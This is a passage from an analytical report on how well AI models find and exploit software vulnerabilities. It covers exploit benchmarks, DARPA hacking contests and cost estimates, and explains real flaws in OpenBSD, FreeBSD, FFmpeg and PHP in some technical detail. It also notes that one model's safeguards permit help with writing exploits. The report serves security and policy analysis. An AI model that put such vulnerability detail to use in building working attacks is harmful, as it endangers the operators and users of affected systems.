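The weaker models have one clear advantage, which is price. MiMo cost $14.56 per run with the new scaffold. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws at that price would have cost about $1,800, or $360 per exploited flaw if it had succeeded only on the same five. The 123 main runs with Mythos Preview cost about $25,000 and exploited 18 flaws, at nearly $1,400 each. An attacker who will take any flaw might therefore do better with the cheaper model, but at these budgets it would not help an attacker who needs one of the flaws that only Mythos Preview can exploit.

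### Known flaws, developers as testers and no defenders

All the flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym were already public, and people had published explanations of some, so a model could have learned an exploit from its training data. Lee and Brumley cannot rule this out, though their changing secrets make a copied exploit likely to fail. Their checks found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit.

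In one case, Mythos Preview is unlikely to have relied on memory. It built an exploit using a plan that Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had discussed in private and dismissed as too complicated. The published exploits worked only some of the time, while the new one worked almost every time, which matters to an attacker who may get only one chance.

The choice of flaws also affects the result. Epoch AI notes that attackers can, or very probably can, use the V8 flaws in ExploitBench to run code. Most flaws in real software are less useful, so Mythos Preview's score of 18 out of 41 overstates how often it could exploit a flaw picked at random. In ExploitGym, which did not select flaws for usefulness, it exploited 17 per cent of the flaws with the mitigations off and 5 per cent with them on.

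Anthropic also helped to create or run most of the tests in which its model did best. It designed and ran the Firefox test and helped to create SCONE-bench. It also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, though Lee and Brumley checked the results and the transcripts. On ExploitGym it ran the trials with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and gave Mythos Preview extra instructions. A Claude model judged those trials. When people checked a sample of 58 successful runs, they found that a Claude judge had wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated flaws and that the OpenAI judge had made no mistakes. That error rate is too low to explain a gap of 157 to 15.

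None of these tests includes a defender. In ExploitGym, the model can reset the target and try again after a failure, and nobody notices a crash. In ExploitBench, running code inside V8 is like taking over one browser tab, so an attacker would still have to escape Chrome's outer sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of making an exploit reliable on an unknown version of the software and hiding it from security tools. Because they omit these barriers, the tests overstate how often anyone would succeed. If skill also helps in overcoming the barriers, the tests understate the best attacker's advantage too.

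### How long a lead in exploit writing lasts

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

How long a lead lasts depends most on open-weight models, because once one catches up, anyone can use the ability. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared open-weight and closed models on 12 security benchmarks and found that the open-weight models were about eight months behind. On real software, about ten months passed between the first system that could find and confirm flaws unaided, with most of its results correct, and the first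 open-weight model that could do so. For results as accurate as an expert's, the delay was nearly 14 months.

The delay seems to be shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In June 2026, some ten weeks after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), a trade-press article, reported that GLM-5.2 found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. But CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its overall cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had built only two Firefox exploits. Both assessments can be right if models differ little in finding flaws but a lot in exploiting them.

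The gap in exploiting may also have closed quickly. In the spring, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 succeeded only four times in ExploitGym and never got past the sandbox in ExploitBench. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview reached its partners. Lbath and colleagues report that, in a test on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview did. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

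This is one benchmark, and Lbath and colleagues class it as weaker evidence than results on real software. Not every open-weight model had caught up, either. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, MiMo-V2.6-Pro exploited only five of the 21 flaws even with the better scaffold. And on a test like CyberGym, where the best models score near the maximum, a weaker model can match their scores without being as good.

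Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months. If GLM 5.3 is as good as its score suggests, that happened in three months. Either way, the lead was far shorter than the 6.9 years that the average secret exploit in the RAND study lasted. But a model's lead differs from an exploit's lifetime, because a rival model that catches up can build its own exploits without making the leader's existing ones stop working.

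Who can use the ability also changes when another model catches up with the leader. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt GPT-5.5 made to write an exploit. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help write exploits, and Z.ai cannot add a filter to the copies of the model's weights already on other people's computers.

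## Automated hacking competitions

In most of the tests in the previous section, the company that made the leading model also ran it or helped build the test. In a contest, an organiser sets the targets, time limit and budget for all entrants and scores them. Rival entrants tune their own systems, so nobody wins by comparing a well-prepared system with a neglected one. A contest can also include an opponent, which the benchmarks did not.

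Contests also have weaknesses. Organisers need to know where the flaws are to score the entries, so they usually plant them in programs they have picked. Lbath and colleagues therefore class results on planted contest flaws as benchmark evidence, not evidence about real software. Each entrant also gets only one scored run, so a computer that crashes scores the same as one that lacks skill.

### Seven machines, then fourteen human teams

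DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first hacking tournament between machines, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven automatic systems each defended a server and attacked the others for about nine hours. The organisers had written about 100 small programs for the event, all new to the competing systems.

Each server held "flags", pieces of secret data that rivals tried to steal. A machine had to find a flaw in a program, write an exploit for it and patch its own copy. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a referee kept sending ordinary requests, mixed in with rivals' attacks, to check that the programs still worked. A machine lost points if its patch damaged the program. The rest of its score was multiplied by its availability, a measure of how well it kept its programs running, according to Communications of the ACM.

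A machine called Mayhem won with 270,042 points and took $2 million. Xandra came second with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish third with 254,452. Mayhem finished less than 11 per cent ahead of the last-placed machine. Mechanical Phish was the best attacker despite coming third. Nighswander (2017), who jokes about being biased towards Mayhem, reports in the mailing-list post *CGC Wrapup Video* that Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs and Mayhem 11. Mayhem had begun to malfunction around round 30 of 96.

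Most of the programs were never broken into, and a machine could keep its points for those by leaving them alone. The close scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the machines differed in attacking skill.

Mayhem then played against people at DEF CON, a hacker conference whose capture-the-flag tournament draws some of the best teams in the world. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, predicted that any finish except last "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15 with 72,047 points, 2 per cent behind the team in fourteenth place, according to the tournament's organiser, LegitBS (2016). LegitBS added that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

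The winning team, PPP, scored 113,555, which was 55 per cent more than the weakest human team. It beat the second-placed team by 15 per cent, the widest gap between adjacent places in the table. This is consistent with steep returns to skill at the very top, though it is only one tournament. The machine nearly matched the fourteenth-best team but was still far behind PPP.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

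DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software instead of specially written programs. Entrants built systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, and the rules forbade human help during a run. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), by Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues, is the fullest account of the final. Ten of the 21 people who wrote it were on the winning team, and the others came from the organiser or two other finalists.

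Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. In 32 tasks, the systems searched a set of recent code changes for flaws, and in the other 16 they searched the whole project. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Systems had no internet access except to approved models and the resources needed for building, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

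A team earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by causing a crash. On the album server, a picture with a 500-character title would have done this. A working patch earned three to six points. Judging whether a warning from a code-checking tool was genuine earned up to one point. Correctly linking the findings about one flaw earned up to seven, and linking them wrongly brought a penalty. The points for triggering or patching a flaw fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline.

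Competitors did not have to turn a crash into access or get past a mitigation, so the contest measures discovery and repair but not conversion, the step at which AI models differed most in the controlled tests.

The semifinal figures below come from the award slides in Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

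| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

These totals combine the work of all seven teams. The second-place system in the final, from Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 flaws and patched 19, far fewer than the seven systems did together.

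The rise from 37 to 86 per cent can't be attributed to progress in AI alone. Systems had four hours and $100 of model use per task at the semifinal, and much more of both at the final, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Each finalist had also received $2 million and another year to work. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models improved over the same period and that teams relied on them more heavily. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

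### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost of a completed task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. A "task" is any success, including a single correct verdict on a warning. The slides list total spending of $359,000, which at $152 per task implies about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. Either the average includes many repeats or it leaves out some of the spending.

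The total divided by the 54 planted flaws found is about $6,600 per flaw, a more useful figure for comparing the contest with other ways of finding flaws. It includes the cost of the patches but not the two years of engineering.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and every finalist found at least one. DARPA counted 18 in real software, 12 in Java projects and six in C, and the teams supplied 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. Their larger figure may include cases confirmed after the awards. The maintainers of one C project independently found and fixed one of the flaws at around the same time.

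These unplanted flaws are better evidence than the planted ones that the systems could help a real attacker or defender, but they are few for a search of 54 million lines of code.

### Models, money or engineering

The highest final score, 392.8, was 41 times the lowest, 9.6. The table shows each team's points for finding and for patching flaws, along with its spending.

| Team | Final score | Finding | Patching | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
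|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $600 | $7,100 |

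Better models explain little of the difference in scores, because the teams bought from the same few companies. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits spent almost the same amount on Anthropic's models ($20,000 and $20,600), yet Team Atlanta scored 80 per cent more. Teams that spent more on models generally ranked higher, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. But a system that crashes stops using models, so some of the low spending may be a result of failure rather than its cause.

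Spending on computing power does not explain the ranking either. Fuzzing Brain spent more than three times as much as Trail of Bits and scored lower. No team used its whole budget. Theori paid $151 per point, Trail of Bits $181 and Team Atlanta $263.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, meaning whether a system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring partway through. The most likely trigger was the network monitor Wireshark, whose compiled test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. By then, Lacrosse had submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug came second at finding flaws but lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches.

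The conclusion favors Team Atlanta, whose system stayed up, but the researchers also report that the system silently failed on every task from one Java project. The team had isolated its modules so that a failure in one part of a task would not stop the others.

In a separate laboratory experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws, and it triggered 34. A basic patching agent correctly fixed 31 when given an input that triggered each flaw. They estimate that a system that applied these standard techniques reliably would have come in the top three, which supports the point about engineering.

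Skill mattered more for the harder flaws. Fuzzing alone triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where many inputs must follow strict formats. Six of the teams found between seven and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, a wider spread than in the points they earned for finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues credit these finds largely to language models, which could read a change to the code and work out an input that reached the flaw.

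The gaps between teams also widened at each step. Team Atlanta earned 1.7 times as many points as Shellphish for finding flaws, 3.1 times as many for patching them and 5.4 times as many for linking flaws to their patches. A team usually needed a crash before it could write a patch, and a successful patch before it could link the two, so failures accumulated as they do in an exploit chain. Some failures came from weaker technique and others from faults in the code connecting a system's parts, and the scores do not separate them.

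Reliability is an ability that an attacker needs to search thousands of programs. But unlike the contestants, an attacker can restart a crashed server, buy a bigger disk and try again the next day. The 41-fold ratio therefore overstates how far apart the teams would be after a month of repairs. Rivals could also close the gap by copying, because all seven finalists agreed to publish their systems' code.

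Awarding prizes by rank made the returns to skill steeper in another way. Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third paid $1.5 million, so a 4 per cent difference in score doubled the prize. A spy's or thief's rewards depend on rank like this only if rivals are after the same target.

### Why a leaderboard mixes skill with volume

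In 2025 an AI system from XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne after filing about 1,060 reports. The firms running the programmes had ruled on 886 reports, judged 72 per cent of those genuine, and fixed 130 of the flaws. In one respect this was a harder test than a contest with planted flaws, because the targets were real and the firms had no reason to judge the reports leniently.

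Hackers climb the leaderboard by accumulating credit. In a simplified case where each genuine report is worth one point, a person who files 50 reports and is right 90 per cent of the time earns 45 points. A machine that files 1,000 and is right 72 per cent of the time earns 720, so it ranks far higher despite an error rate nearly three times as high. The ranking also would not reflect whether the flaws the person found were ones that nobody else could find.

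The rank also doesn't account for effort. XBOW's record is good evidence that a machine can do a large amount of acceptable work cheaply enough to be worth doing. It doesn't show that the system was a better hacker than the people ranked below it, or that a slightly better system would earn much more. The 130 fixes are a firmer lower limit on the reports' value, though firms are often slow to fix even serious flaws.

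### Working exploits and capture the flag

Pwn2Own tests exploitation, which the AI Cyber Challenge left out. Researchers attack up-to-date commercial products and win money if their exploits work in front of the judges. At the Berlin event in May 2026, they demonstrated 47 zero-days and earned $1.29 million, according to the newsletter AI Central, though the organiser's own results would be a firmer source. The products they broke into included AI coding tools such as Codex and Cursor.

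The prizes averaged about $27,000 per flaw, twice what Google paid for an exceptional report in late 2024 and a tiny fraction of a broker's price for a phone exploit. The totals show that a contest lasting a few days can reveal dozens of working attacks on patched products, but not how unevenly the prize money was divided among the entrants. Researchers prepare in private, so nobody can say how much effort each attack took.

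Capture-the-flag contests now allow a more direct comparison between people and AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared human entrants with three AI agents that worked alone. On one forensics puzzle, people succeeded 86 per cent of the time and all three agents succeeded. On a harder one, people succeeded 12 per cent of the time and one of the three agents succeeded. With only three agents, a single lucky run would be enough to produce the agents' higher success rate on the harder puzzle.

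All three agents understood the puzzles well at the start. When they failed, they tended to keep guessing, which the study compares to playing a slot machine. In one system, a "manager" agent handed out work to other agents, many of which repeated work already done. Adding more agents gains little if they all do the same thing, as with fuzzers that do not share their inputs.

Bajaj and colleagues describe what a more skilled human can still add. They entered kernelCTF, a contest in which Google pays for working exploits against the Linux kernel. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, their fuzzer found a flaw that had been in the kernel for more than four years, and an agent worked out the cause within several hours. The agent then spent two days trying to exploit the flaw but kept failing, because a mitigation shut down the attacking process before it could reuse the freed memory.

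A human expert got past the obstacle by using an unrelated networking component to delay the second release of the memory. After more advice on which kind of memory to use, the agent finished the exploit, which ran code despite the kernel's other mitigations and won $10,000. The agent did most of the work, measured in hours, but without the expert it would have produced only a crash and won no prize. In the controlled tests, newer models got past barriers that had stopped Opus 4.6, so an agent might need less human help in the same contest now.

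## Flaws that AI systems found in real software

In most of the tests and contests so far, someone knew where the flaws were before the search began. Nobody knows where all the flaws in real software are, so a list of the flaws an AI system found can show their number and severity, but not how many the system missed. Many of these lists also come from companies that sell the models. However, a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published, and the software's maintainers can check each report.

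### From Big Sleep to Firefox

Google's AI agent Big Sleep reported zero-days in real code as early as 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues. They also say that by October 2025, half a year before Mythos Preview, agents had found, confirmed and patched real flaws without human help.

Results in 2025 were very uneven, though. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Romy Haik of the security firm ULTRARED, in which one language model directed several others as they attacked deliberately vulnerable machines. The system found five flaws, while ULTRARED's ordinary scanner found nearly 100 on the same targets. ULTRARED sells that scanner, so it benefits from the comparison. The system did badly because the models often demonstrated a flaw without noticing. They also reported flaws that did not exist. Hackaday adds that poor reports written by language models had become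 a serious problem for disclosure programmes by then.

The flaws in Anthropic's exploit test came from a two-week search of Firefox with Opus 4.6. The model went through nearly 6,000 files of code, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports described real bugs. Both statements can be true, because most bugs don't affect security.

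All 112 flaws were real, largely because of how Anthropic checked them. A tool called Address Sanitizer stops a program as soon as it touches memory that it shouldn't, so the model did not have to judge whether it had succeeded. Haik's system had to judge this itself and was bad at it. This kind of check works only for flaws in how a program handles memory. It would miss a login page that lets in the wrong person, for example, because nothing crashes.

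### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic used a simple scaffold to search for flaws with Mythos Preview. Its researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies of the model at once and told each to concentrate on a different file, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. This avoids the repeated work that held back some of the AI agents in capture-the-flag contests.

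The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and copies of the model started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important, which filtered out reports of bugs that would affect one user in a million.

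One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a flaw that had been there for 27 years, and the run that found it cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who wanted the most serious flaw would have had to pay for all thousand runs, though settling for any finding would have cost much less. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives an average of at most $417 to $833 per finding.

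Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to the model, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix important software before other models caught up.

### A number that is too low and too high at once

The OpenBSD flaw shows what skill can add to brute search. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the sender numbers every byte and the receiver reports which bytes have arrived. If bytes 11 to 14 go missing, the receiver can acknowledge 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender has to resend only the gap. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. Each new acknowledgement can shrink a gap, delete it or add another one at the end of the list.

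The code checks that the end of an acknowledged range is plausible but does not check the start, which is usually harmless. It also has a mistake in how it updates its list of gaps. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only gap and adds a new one, the code tries to attach the new gap to the entry it just deleted, and the machine crashes.

A single range should never both delete the gap and add a new one. It has to start at or before the first missing byte to delete the gap, but a new gap is added only if the range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is a larger number.

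But the byte numbers wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD works out which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other, which gives the right answer only if the gap between them is less than half of that 4.3 billion. For real byte numbers, it always is. Because the code never checks the start of the range, an attacker can send one that makes the gap almost exactly half. Both comparisons then go wrong, so the start passes as both low enough and high enough, and the machine crashes.

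If the first missing byte and the highest acknowledged byte are 1,000 apart, only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starts meet both conditions. A fuzzer would have to send one of them over a connection that had exactly one gap at the time. It would get no sign that it was close, because ordinary traffic already runs the code that deletes a gap and the code that adds one. Someone who reads the code and understands the subtraction can calculate the right value. In Böhme and Falk's model, a bug that almost no random input would trigger becomes a common one for this kind of searcher.

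Mythos Preview found a similar flaw in FFmpeg, the video library. An attacker has to build a single video frame out of 65,536 slices, while real frames have a handful. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010.

Pesoli and colleagues object to judging a discovery by the age of the flaw. An old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, and someone may already know about a flaw that nobody has published. Exploit developers have searched the same projects for more than twenty years and do not announce what they find. The age of the OpenBSD flaw therefore shows only that it stayed in the public code for 27 years. The arithmetic above is better evidence that it was hard to find.

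### Which of the finds gave access

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine repeatedly, but not take control of it. Carlini and colleagues describe four memory flaws in some detail, and only one of them led to control.

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Crash any machine that answers over the network |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | Crash the program; an exploit would be difficult |
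| A program that runs virtual machines (not named) | Not given | Crash the host; the model could not build an exploit |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Take full control over the internet, without a password |

The FreeBSD flaw closely resembles the overlong photo title. FreeBSD's network file-sharing code copies up to 400 bytes from a request into a space with 96 bytes left. Several mitigations that would normally have stopped an exploit were missing. The compiler usually adds a guard value that reveals this kind of overflow, but it omitted the guard here because the programmer had declared the space as numbers instead of text. FreeBSD also doesn't randomize the memory layout of its kernel.

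Mythos Preview still had to solve two problems. It needed a 16-byte code that the server accepts only if it matches an existing entry, and it found another request that reveals most of the information needed to work out a matching code. Its instructions were also five times too long for the available space, so it split them across six requests. It did all this without human help, after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. An independent company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. That exploit appears to be the one that Calif, a Californian security firm, published on 31 March 2026, a week before Anthropic's post. Both models could therefore exploit this flaw, but the weaker one needed an expert's guidance.

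In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but several thousand scans produced no exploit that worked over the network. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control.

The published examples probably understate the model's ability, because Anthropic could discuss only flaws that had been fixed. Carlini and colleagues say that the unpublished flaws include a chain of four that lets a web page escape both of a browser's sandboxes. Even so, the published examples are consistent with the controlled tests, because finding flaws in old, well-tested code was fairly cheap and most of the work and failures came afterwards.

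### Who confirmed the thousands

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. At the time of this claim, in April 2026, over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched and therefore secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which let outsiders check later that it had those reports at the time, but don't prove that the flaws are serious.

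The other check came from security contractors whom Anthropic hired to test reports before sending them on. They reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 per cent, and to within one level on 98 per cent. This is good evidence that the model can judge its own finds, which Haik's system could not do. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of finds as a whole, because Anthropic sent the contractors the reports that looked most severe, and the rest may be less reliable. A severity rating also does not show that anyone can build an exploit.

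Mozilla's experience is a better test, because the people who checked the flaws also had to fix them. Mozilla ran Mythos Preview inside a system it had built on its fuzzing infrastructure. The system wrote and ran test cases on many temporary machines, discarded duplicates and tracked each bug until a fix shipped. According to Mozilla's figures, as reported by Pesoli and colleagues, the model identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, so if those include all 271, Mythos Preview found nearly two-thirds of them.

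Opus 4.6 had recently searched Firefox, and Mozilla had released version 148 with fixes for the flaws it found in the JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview then found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6 had. A better search can clearly find many flaws in code that a good search has just covered. It is unclear how much of the twelvefold difference comes from the model, because Mozilla's system was more elaborate than the one Anthropic had used and no figures allow a comparison of the effort spent on each search.

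Reports from other people who use AI tools are often much worse. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who now runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, told AFP in October 2026 that there is "a lot of noise", according to Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). Some reported flaws do not exist, and others are in software that is never exposed to the internet. Much of the work of checking reports falls to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. They may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code and try to reproduce an attack before they can reject a report, and Pesoli and colleagues think this could cause more delay than the search for flaws. The checking also affects whether genuine flaws get fixed.

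### The price of a report and the price of an exploit

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of this work. Their main point is that a suspicion, a confirmed flaw and a working exploit are different products with different costs, although people often call all three "bugs". Their model divides the money spent up to each stage by the number of items that survive it:

cost per confirmed flaw = (search + checking) / (reports × share that are vulnerabilities)

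cost per proven exploit = (search + checking + exploit work) / (reports × share that are vulnerabilities × share of those that are exploitable)

The Firefox project gives most of the numbers. There were 112 reports, of which 22, or 19.6 per cent, were vulnerabilities, so each accepted vulnerability took about five reports. Anthropic has not published what the search cost. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for it, and half an hour to two hours of an expert's time to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking then costs $5,600 to $56,000, as much as the search or more. The exploit work is the $4,000 that Anthropic spent to get two exploits from Opus 4.6. Combining the low assumptions and the high ones gives this:

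| Product | Number | Cost of each, low | Cost of each, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, before anyone checks it | 112 | $45 | $179 |
| Confirmed vulnerability | 22 | $482 | $3,455 |
| Confirmed vulnerability of high severity | 14 | $757 | $5,429 |
| Crude exploit | 2 | $7,300 | $40,000 |

An exploit costs about 160 to 220 times as much as a report, and the figure in the last row is still too low. The two exploits worked only with the sandbox off, so a criminal would have needed at least one more flaw to do any harm. The $4,000 also covers only the fees for using the model.

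By this formula, an attacker gains more from a model that can exploit a larger share of flaws than from a cheaper search. In the low case, halving the cost of the search would cut the cost of each exploit by about a sixth, from $14,600 to $12,100. Doubling the share of flaws that the model can exploit would halve it. Mythos Preview's results in the Firefox exploit test suggest that a better model can raise that share by much more than a factor of two.

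A defender such as Mozilla does not need an exploit to justify adding a missing length check, so only the first two rows of the table apply to it. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that cheaper search helps defenders more directly than attackers, as long as somebody has time to check the reports and write the fixes. The table's checking costs are assumptions, and actual costs may fall quickly where a tool such as AddressSanitizer can confirm a flaw automatically.

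### FFmpeg for $10,000 and for $1,000

A lead in finding flaws would be worth less if a cheaper system could find the same ones. Two searches of FFmpeg allow a rough comparison. Mythos Preview's search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. According to AI Central, in June 2026 the start-up depthfirst spent about $1,000 on computing to run an AI agent over FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines of code, and reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some dating from 2003.

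AI Central contrasts this with a single 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found for ten times the money. The comparison understates Mythos Preview's results, because the $10,000 also paid for finding several other flaws in FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many flaws it found in total, so its price per flaw can't be compared with depthfirst's $48. Neither account compares the severity of the two sets of flaws or lists which flaws appear in both.

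Depthfirst's $1,000 search found 21 flaws after Mythos Preview's $10,000 search had finished, but the price difference matters less than how many of the same flaws both systems found. If depthfirst found mostly the same flaws, a system that anyone could afford had matched a restricted model within about two months. If it found mostly different ones, both searches had missed many flaws, and a rival with a different method could keep finding flaws that the leader had missed. Users had received fixes for only three of the flaws Mythos Preview found by the time Anthropic described them in April, so depthfirst may have found some that Anthropic had already reported privately.

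Pesoli and colleagues warn against judging a system by whether it can recognise known flaws, since finding the right place in the code is much of the work. They would instead measure how much time and money it takes to make its first useful find in a large codebase. By that measure, depthfirst's result counts for more than rediscovering known flaws, because its agent searched all of FFmpeg.

A commercially available model has also produced a complete exploit for about $25. In July 2026 a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to attack WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, he adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and told the model to use at most four agents and work for at least six hours. The model found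 a way to inject commands into a WordPress site's database and used it to take control of the server.

Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for such an attack, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). The researcher found the initial flaw fairly easy to understand, but he called the steps from there to full control "completely absurd". The model wrote those steps in four hours, and he needed much longer to understand them. The $25 cost, like the $50 for OpenBSD, covers only the run that worked, so the budget for a new search must also cover runs that fail. Still, the brokers' price is 20,000 times that cost, so a search could fail a great many times and still cost less than the exploit would sell for.

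The gap lasted only days, because brokers pay for flaws that are secret and this one did not stay secret. Searchlight Cyber held back its description over a weekend so that site owners could install the fix. In that time two other firms, Calif and Hacktron, worked out the full chain, though they had the patch to study and did not have to find the flaw from scratch.

### Three groups and one old weakness

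The best-documented case of rediscovery in 2026 concerns PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. When a PHP server runs out of memory during a request, it jumps straight to its clean-up routine and may leave half-built data behind. The next request can treat that data as valid. An attacker who controls its contents can run code on the server without a password, regardless of what software the site uses. The name PHP2Shell covers the two flaws of this kind.

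OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* traces the weakness to 2004, when Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable PHP flaw connected with the memory limit. A user reported a related problem in 2020, and the French firm Quarkslab saw the behaviour again in 2024 while auditing PHP's source code. That audit, by Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues, listed two high-severity issues, six medium and nine low. Nobody showed how to exploit the memory weakness, and the small PHP team argued for two years about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

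Several groups then turned it into a working attack within weeks. OKDIARIO gives dates from the firms' timelines, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* adds OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools |
| 1 August | Ryan Austin of Calif finds several ways to attack it |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP; OpenAI's own researchers find it the same day |
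| 19 August | Wiz, a security company that Google owns, finds its first flaw |
| About 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record attempted attacks |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixes |

Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, asked an AI agent whether a WordPress weakness would also work against Drupal, another program for building websites. After eight hours the agent reported that it would not, but that it had come across a problem in PHP, according to UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays an article in TIME. Tzadik at first thought the model had made a mistake, and his team needed several more days to understand and reproduce the flaw.

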